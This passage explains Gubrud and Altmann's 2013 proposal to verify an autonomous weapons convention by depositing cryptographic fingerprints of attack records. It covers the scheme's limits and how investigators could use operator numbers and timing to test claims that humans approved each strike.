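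Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), proposed checking records of attacks rather than inspecting the drones. An army would save the video and the operator's commands from each attack, compute a short digital fingerprint of that record, and deposit the fingerprint with an international body. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the attack, so the army could keep its secrets. If investigators later questioned a strike, the army would give them the record and they would recompute the fingerprint, which would not match if even one frame of the video had been changed.

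A matching fingerprint proves that nobody has altered the record since the deposit, but the record could have been false from the start. An army could invent an operator's command before computing the fingerprint, or fail to record an attack at all. To detect this, investigators would need other evidence, such as wreckage, witnesses and the number of fingerprints deposited that day.

Investigators could also compare the number of attacks with the number of people available to approve them. If 500 drones struck separate targets within a minute and only ten operators were on duty, each operator would have had to approve a target every 1.2 seconds. Without seeing any of the software, investigators could then reject the claim that people had considered each target during that minute. If the army replied that its operators had chosen the targets hours earlier, it would have to produce records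 of those choices.
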